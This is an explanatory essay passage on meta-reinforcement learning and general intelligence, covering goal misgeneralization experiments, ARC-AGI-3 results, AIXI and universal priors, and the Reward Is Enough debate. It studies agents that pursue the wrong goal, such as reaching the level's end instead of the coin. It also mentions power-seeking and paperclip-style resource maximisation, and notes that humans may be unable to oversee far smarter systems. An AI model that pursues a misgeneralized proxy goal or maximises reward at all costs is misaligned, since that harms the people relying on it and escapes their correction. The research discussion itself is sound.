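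The coin's position doesn't have to vary over the whole level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect it wherever it was placed. In mazes, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

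Training with more variety in one feature may leave another ambiguous. In a different maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the training reward didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered.

These agents had no memory and did not receive their rewards as inputs. A meta-trained agent could notice that reaching the end of the level earned no reward and look elsewhere in the next episode, but only if its training had included lifetimes in which the reward was not in the usual place. Otherwise, it would be like the robot that searches only the squares where it has found the mark before.

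### How rare the revealing tasks can be

An average score may give too little weight to the training tasks that separate the right goal from the wrong one, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the best possible return in every maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them. An agent that always goes to the corner instead of the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average, the agent can be left with the wrong goal.

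They propose minimising the agent's worst *regret* instead. In task $m$, regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$G_m(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_m(\pi') - V_m(\pi)$$

The corner-seeking agent has a regret of up to 1 in the revealing mazes, however rare they are. A training program that selects mazes for high regret will therefore choose these repeatedly. If training brings the worst regret below 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average under any mixture of the mazes.

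In experiments with three small games, agents trained with ordinary random sampling learned the wrong goal in two of them until the revealing levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods taught agents the right goal at 1%, and some did so with even fewer revealing levels.

The program has to know the best possible return in each level, which is the approach's weak point. In a game where the agent needed keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling because it estimated this return from the agent's own past results, which were misleading. The approach also requires a generator that can produce levels that reveal the agent's confusion and a correct reward for them. It cannot help with a confusion that no available task exposes.

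Another approach lets the agent learn from the new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that continued to learn in levels with the coin in new places, without reward information, and reports that it generalised correctly to the coin. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which one the designer wanted. Without a reward, it needs some other assumption to choose between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention research on agents that can ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar, which gives them information about the goal when they need it.

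### Goals left over from earlier training

The order of training also affects an agent's goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most agents trained on one object for three million steps, then on another for three million more. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

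Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The prediction was correct for about 90% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores.

The agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is too early to state a general rule about which features agents prefer.

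These agents trained on only one or two goals. An agent trained on thousands might keep fewer habits from any one goal, but an automatic curriculum presents tasks in a particular order, and that order could lead to similar habits.

The experiments also involve very simple agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the experiments are therefore weak evidence that advanced AI systems will pursue catastrophic goals. A small network may collect keys and neglect the chests, but any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. The paper adds that no known case of misgeneralisation is close to as severe as the catastrophic scenario requires.

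The argument is persuasive when the goal is given as an instruction. A model that understands "open the chests" can tell the two goals apart in a way the small networks couldn't. But understanding a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it. If collecting keys and opening chests earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't favor the chests, whether the learner is a language model or a small network. The preference has to come from the instruction, which happens only if the model has learned to follow instructions that conflict with its habits. Experiments in small mazes can't show how reliably large models do this.

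### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can find the goal as well as reach it. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes it as a challenge to adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments. A player has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is from how the screen changes, the conventions of other games, and whether it reaches the next level.

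The best frontier model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September. The run cost $26,000. AI systems can therefore now discover goals without instructions, at least in games of this kind.

The score depends heavily on how much information the model retains. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, software that connects any model to the games and carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes results from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.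 The Standard figure is the fairer comparison between models from different companies.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its past reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Its earlier low score was therefore partly due to lost memory, which would also stop a meta-trained agent from using what it had learned in earlier episodes.

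These results measure how well a model adapts, but don't show which part of its training made that possible. Pretraining on text about games, ordinary reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could all contribute, so the results are not evidence for meta-reinforcement learning in particular. The score also combines finding the goal with working out the rules, so a failed game doesn't show which of the two the model failed to do.

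ARC Prize also cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, Live Science reports. Such puzzles also make the goal easier to confirm, because reaching the next level confirms that the player has done something right. A robot that tidies a kitchen the wrong way may get no sign of its mistake until someone complains.

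## The argument from many tasks to general intelligence

Some researchers hope that training on a wide enough range of tasks will lead to general intelligence. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), for example, suggests that broad exposure to different tasks could bring AI closer to that goal. For meta-reinforcement learning, the argument depends on five premises.

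1. General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn fast, across a wide range of environments.
2. Meta-reinforcement learning optimises that ability.
3. People can build a wide enough task distribution.
4. What the agent learns carries over to tasks outside the distribution.
5. The computation is affordable.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the first premise into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

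$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

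Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns a reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that earns 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.19. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward.

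If $Z$ is the sum of all the weights, dividing by it turns them into probabilities:

$$\frac{\Upsilon(\pi)}{Z} = \sum_{\mu \in E} p(\mu)\, V_\mu^\pi, \qquad p(\mu) = \frac{2^{-K(\mu)}}{Z}$$

This is the outer score of meta-reinforcement learning when every computable environment is a task and the lifetime never ends. The Bayes-adaptive policy for this distribution of tasks achieves the highest possible score. Hutter had earlier named this agent AIXI.

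Every environment in the sum must still supply a reward. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit it to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language. They decided to give the agent a reward signal instead, and concede that "in a sense its goal is fixed", although the reward can be for anything. Even the widest distribution they could define therefore has a reward function for each task and one fixed score across all tasks.

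The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who rejects it can keep the first premise but needs another way to weight the environments.

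A high score also doesn't require much learning. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, and point out that an agent could come close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough early steps. Legg and Hutter would accept such an agent as intelligent, since they judge agents only by performance.

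François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a definition that gives no credit for memorised answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a set of tasks of

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two agents become equally good at a new maze, one after ten attempts and the other after one. If the faster agent had already practised on millions of similar mazes, it may rank lower on Chollet's measure of intelligence because it started with far more relevant knowledge. AdA adapted to new XLand tasks within minutes, but part of that speed came from what it had already learned about XLand in training.

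Both definitions support some form of the first premise. They differ on how well meta-reinforcement learning fits it, because the outer score gives full credit for anything the agent carries over from training.

### When the best average policy never explores

The formula for $\Upsilon$ is the best support for the second premise, since it has the same form as the outer score. Mikulik and colleagues also found that trained networks closely approximated the Bayes-adaptive policy on small problems. But Leike and Hutter proved that such a policy can perform very badly if its prior is bad, even when the prior gives some probability to every computable environment.

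Their construction starts with any fixed rule of behaviour, such as always turning left. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. The *dogmatic prior* is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. An agent that has followed the rule so far gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 91%. Breaking the rule can then be worth at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it would earn the maximum in the remaining 9% of cases. The agent therefore keeps to the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than 0.1. It never discovers its mistake, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ produce the same observations until the agent breaks the rule.

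In a bandit problem, an agent with this prior can stay forever on any arm that gives a small reward. In a prediction game, it can follow a rule that gets only a third of the answers right, while tossing a coin would get half. Leike and Hutter extend the result from AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general. The earlier agent that never tried the risky arm was a milder case of the same problem.

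The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed to learn eventually may have to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter.

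Defenders of the second premise can reply that the result depends on irreversible mistakes. Leike and Hutter make an exception for MDPs in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead. Resets between episodes gave AdA some protection by limiting the harm from mistakes it made while exploring in the simulator, but an agent that has learned to rely on resets may explore too boldly where there are none.

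### No distribution is neutral

A designer cannot produce general ability by treating all possible tasks equally to avoid a bad prior. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if neither checks the same point twice.

Suppose each of the 100 squares on the robot's floor holds a reward of 1 or 0, and all $2^{100}$ arrangements are equally likely. After the robot has checked 99 squares, the chance of a reward on the last one is still 50%, so no search order is better than another. Learning helps only if some arrangements are more likely than others, for instance because rewards tend to lie in rows.

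The theorem therefore shows that an agent can be general only relative to a set of assumptions about which tasks are likely, not that general intelligence is impossible. The usual reply is that the world is far from random, so an agent only needs to be good at problems with some structure.

A *universal prior*, such as the one in Legg and Hutter's measure, assumes as little structure as possible. It gives every computable environment some probability and favours those with short programs. In theory, this works very well for prediction. *Solomonoff induction*, the ideal predictor based on such a prior, makes fewer than $N$ mistakes in total on any sequence that an $N$-bit program generates, even if the sequence is infinite.

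The choice of reference machine also matters, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for agents that act. One of their machines reads the first bits of each program as a random key, which it uses to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions leads to the same result, so an agent with a short enough lifetime has no reason to prefer one action over another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

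The measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of reference machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural, but note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

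In practice, a designer can guide the choice of reference machine by building tasks that resemble the ones people care about, as DeepMind did with XLand's objects and rules. This is a good answer to the objection that an artificial prior can be designed to ruin the agent. But the agent's generality then depends partly on what the designer knew about the world.

### Sampling tasks from a universal machine

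Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate a universal distribution. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and trained networks to predict the programs' outputs. Since the programs could run forever, the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps and limited it to 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. In theory, this kind of training would approach Solomonoff induction with looser limits, more data and large enough networks.

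A program drawn at random could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance is negligible. Even a particular program of ten instructions would turn up only about once in 280 million draws if all seven instructions were equally likely. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. Different programs can produce the same output, so a given output is more likely than any single program that produces it. Sampling the instructions unevenly also increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, uneven sampling keeps the distribution universal.

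These networks predicted symbols but took no actions and received no rewards, so the experiment tests only part of the argument. Turning the generator into a source of reinforcement learning tasks would require programs that respond to actions and give rewards. Many random programs would probably give rewards that don't depend on the agent's actions. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, an intricate environment that always gives the highest reward, so even an agent that does nothing is optimal. Someone would have to filter out such tasks, as AdA's designers did.

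### Whether learning carries over

If a distribution covers every computable environment, hardly anything lies outside it, so the argument barely needs the fourth premise. But real training covers only a limited sample of environments, so transfer to environments outside that sample matters.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on two kinds of data not used in training. The first was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained on random programs transferred best to these tasks, but their accuracy rose only slightly. The second was a set of sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, transferred best to these. These results are evidence that networks can learn some reusable patterns from random programs, but they fall far short of showing general ability.

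Longer sequences caused more trouble. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks directly on the second kind of data, the largest transformer matched the best possible predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. A transformer can therefore match the ideal predictor at its training length without learning a procedure that works on longer sequences.

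Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain why a good average can hide failures like this in rare environments. They consider a predictor whose total loss on the training distribution exceeds the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits. Its additional squared error is at most $0.69\,\eta$ when averaged over training environments, but can be on the order of $\eta / w$ in a single environment with prior probability $w$.

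Suppose, for example, one opening sequence occurs in only one of every $2^{20}$ training sequences, about one in a million. Whenever a flawed predictor sees this opening, it predicts each of the next 100,000 symbols by coin toss. Each toss adds at most 1 bit of loss, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by less than 0.1 bits. In an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor gets about half of those symbols wrong, even if the ideal predictor would get nearly all of them right.

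Under a universal prior, the potential error grows with $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$, so 20 more bits of complexity multiply it by about a million. Giving an environment some probability in training therefore doesn't ensure that the agent is prepared for it. Li and Teng also study test distributions that differ from the training distribution. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in testing as in training, the average additional error is on the order of $\log C + C\eta$. An environment that never occurs in training has no finite $C$, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

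The theory also suggests that designers can remedy this by giving an important family of environments a chosen share $\lambda$ of the training data. The guarantee for that family then depends on $\lambda$ rather than on how rare the family was. Raising its share from one in a million to 1% reduces the term $\eta/\lambda$ by a factor of 10,000. But designers can do this only for families they have thought of. Li and Teng's theorems also cover only prediction. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked themselves.

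Results with reward-seeking agents are similarly mixed. AdA adapted to most new XLand tasks, but agents trained on Meta-World did poorly on new types of task. ORBIT's gains on unfamiliar games are better evidence of transfer, but its model had already learned from a huge amount of text.

### What it would cost

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K(\mu)$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter add that even if a program could, working out all the possible futures would be infeasible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so it doesn't readily give a practical test.

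Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us call it more intelligent. That is reasonable for a definition, but a prediction that training will produce general intelligence has to account for how much computation the training needs, because nobody can carry out training they can't afford.

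The best argument that this approach is computationally feasible is that the huge search happens only once, during training. Training compresses that search into a network, which can then adapt to each new task with little compute. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, larger networks also came closer to the ideal. But the compute required may rise steeply as tasks become more complex. A naively designed network might need 1,000 layers to reproduce a program that runs for 1,000 steps, although it could use fewer if it found shortcuts. AdA's training already took a lot of compute, although its world had only a few shapes and colours.

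Meta-training takes much less compute when it starts from a language model, as the comparison of ORBIT with AdA suggested. This makes the fifth premise more plausible but weakens the conclusion, because much of the resulting ability may come from human text rather than from the many tasks.

### Automating the whole process

Jeff Clune, who co-created POET, expects more from automation than from hand-designed task distributions. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposes *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn to produce general AI by themselves. The research would have three pillars: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which agents train.

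Clune's main argument is that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. He contrasts his approach with the "manual path", in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and someone eventually has to combine them. Natural selection also suggests that a process without a designer can produce general intelligence.

DiscoRL, published in 2025, supports Clune's pillar on learning algorithms, because its learned rule outperformed rules written by experts. Automatic curricula and POET are steps toward generated environments. But this route still needs something like the third and fourth premises, since the generator must keep producing useful variety and what agents learn must carry over. It may also require much more computation. Evolution ran for billions of years across a whole planet of organisms, and nobody knows how much of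 that process a computer could skip.

### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that one reward can be enough to produce general intelligence if the environment is complex enough. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually run a company.

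On this view, the world supplies the variety that meta-reinforcement learning gets from a task distribution. The agent has to solve many different problems to get more pebbles, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each problem. If the thesis is right, a wide range of tasks matters a great deal for intelligence, but varying the reward function may not matter at all.

The thesis leaves largely open how an agent would reach general intelligence. An agent that finds enough pebbles on one beach may never learn to persuade anyone because, like an agent with a dogmatic prior that never leaves its routine, it doesn't explore alternatives. Training on many generated tasks can force an agent to practise skills that it could neglect under a single reward.

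In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents can learn a lot by maximising reward but object to making the reward a single number, or scalar. They argue that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that combining these objectives into a weighted sum can rule out some good compromises.

Suppose a kitchen robot can cook three meals, each scored for taste and health. One scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, another scores 0 for taste and 1 for health, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. If taste has weight $w$ and health has weight $1 - w$, the compromise always earns 0.4, while the better of the other two earns at least 0.5. So the compromise never earns the most under any choice of weights, although a diner who wants every meal to be both tasty and healthy would prefer it.

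This is a strong objection to weighted sums, and Silver and colleagues give weighted combinations as an example of what a scalar reward can represent. It is a weaker objection to scalar rewards in general. For example, if the reward were the lower of the meal's two scores, the robot would choose the compromise. However, no scalar reward can represent certain goals, such as strict orders of priority.

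Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives only a total reward has no basis for adapting when its goals change. If it learned about taste and health separately, it could switch as soon as the diner's priorities changed. Meta-reinforcement learning partly answers this objection. Even if each task has a scalar reward, an agent can train on tasks with many different weightings, though it still has to find out which weighting applies.

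Their other main worry is safety. An agent that directs everything toward collecting pebbles resembles the machine in the well-known thought experiment that uses all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend giving the agent multiple explicit objectives and having people repeatedly review and adjust its choices. They admit that people may be unable to oversee a system much more intelligent than themselves.

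Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal to let users adjust the reward is somewhat closer to this position because it combines many measured signals. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the agent should receive those signals separately or only their combined value.

### Learning from human data

Pretraining on human data may instead supply most of the generality, with reinforcement learning mainly teaching a model to use it. Grau-Moya and colleagues give one reason to expect this. People wrote the books, code and conversations that language models learn from, so the data fit the problems people want to solve, whereas a universal machine may give those problems almost no probability.

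Pretraining can be a form of meta-learning. Li and Teng treat each training sequence as the product of a hidden source, such as a particular kind of text. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the source from the context, just as a meta-trained agent infers its task. The ideal predictor is again a Bayesian mixture. Much of the argument from many tasks can therefore apply to language models trained without task rewards, although their training still has one fixed score, prediction accuracy.

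This interpretation supports the idea that variety produces general ability, but not that the variety has to consist of reinforcement learning tasks. The ORBIT and LaMer experiments fit the interpretation fairly well, because their models could already understand the games before meta-training.

Silver and Sutton argue that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that further progress will have to come from agents' own experience. Predicting what people write also differs from finding out what works. A model's pretraining data describes many experiments, but the model chose none of them, so it may still need training that rewards it for seeking information.

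Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to build in through special training schemes. They add that without precise definitions and measurements, it is hard to tell whether these abilities are genuine meta-learning. A more direct test would train two copies of the same network with equal computation, one mostly on human text and the other mostly on generated tasks. Both would then get the same amount of meta-training and be tested on unfamiliar games whose rules they could discover only by acting.
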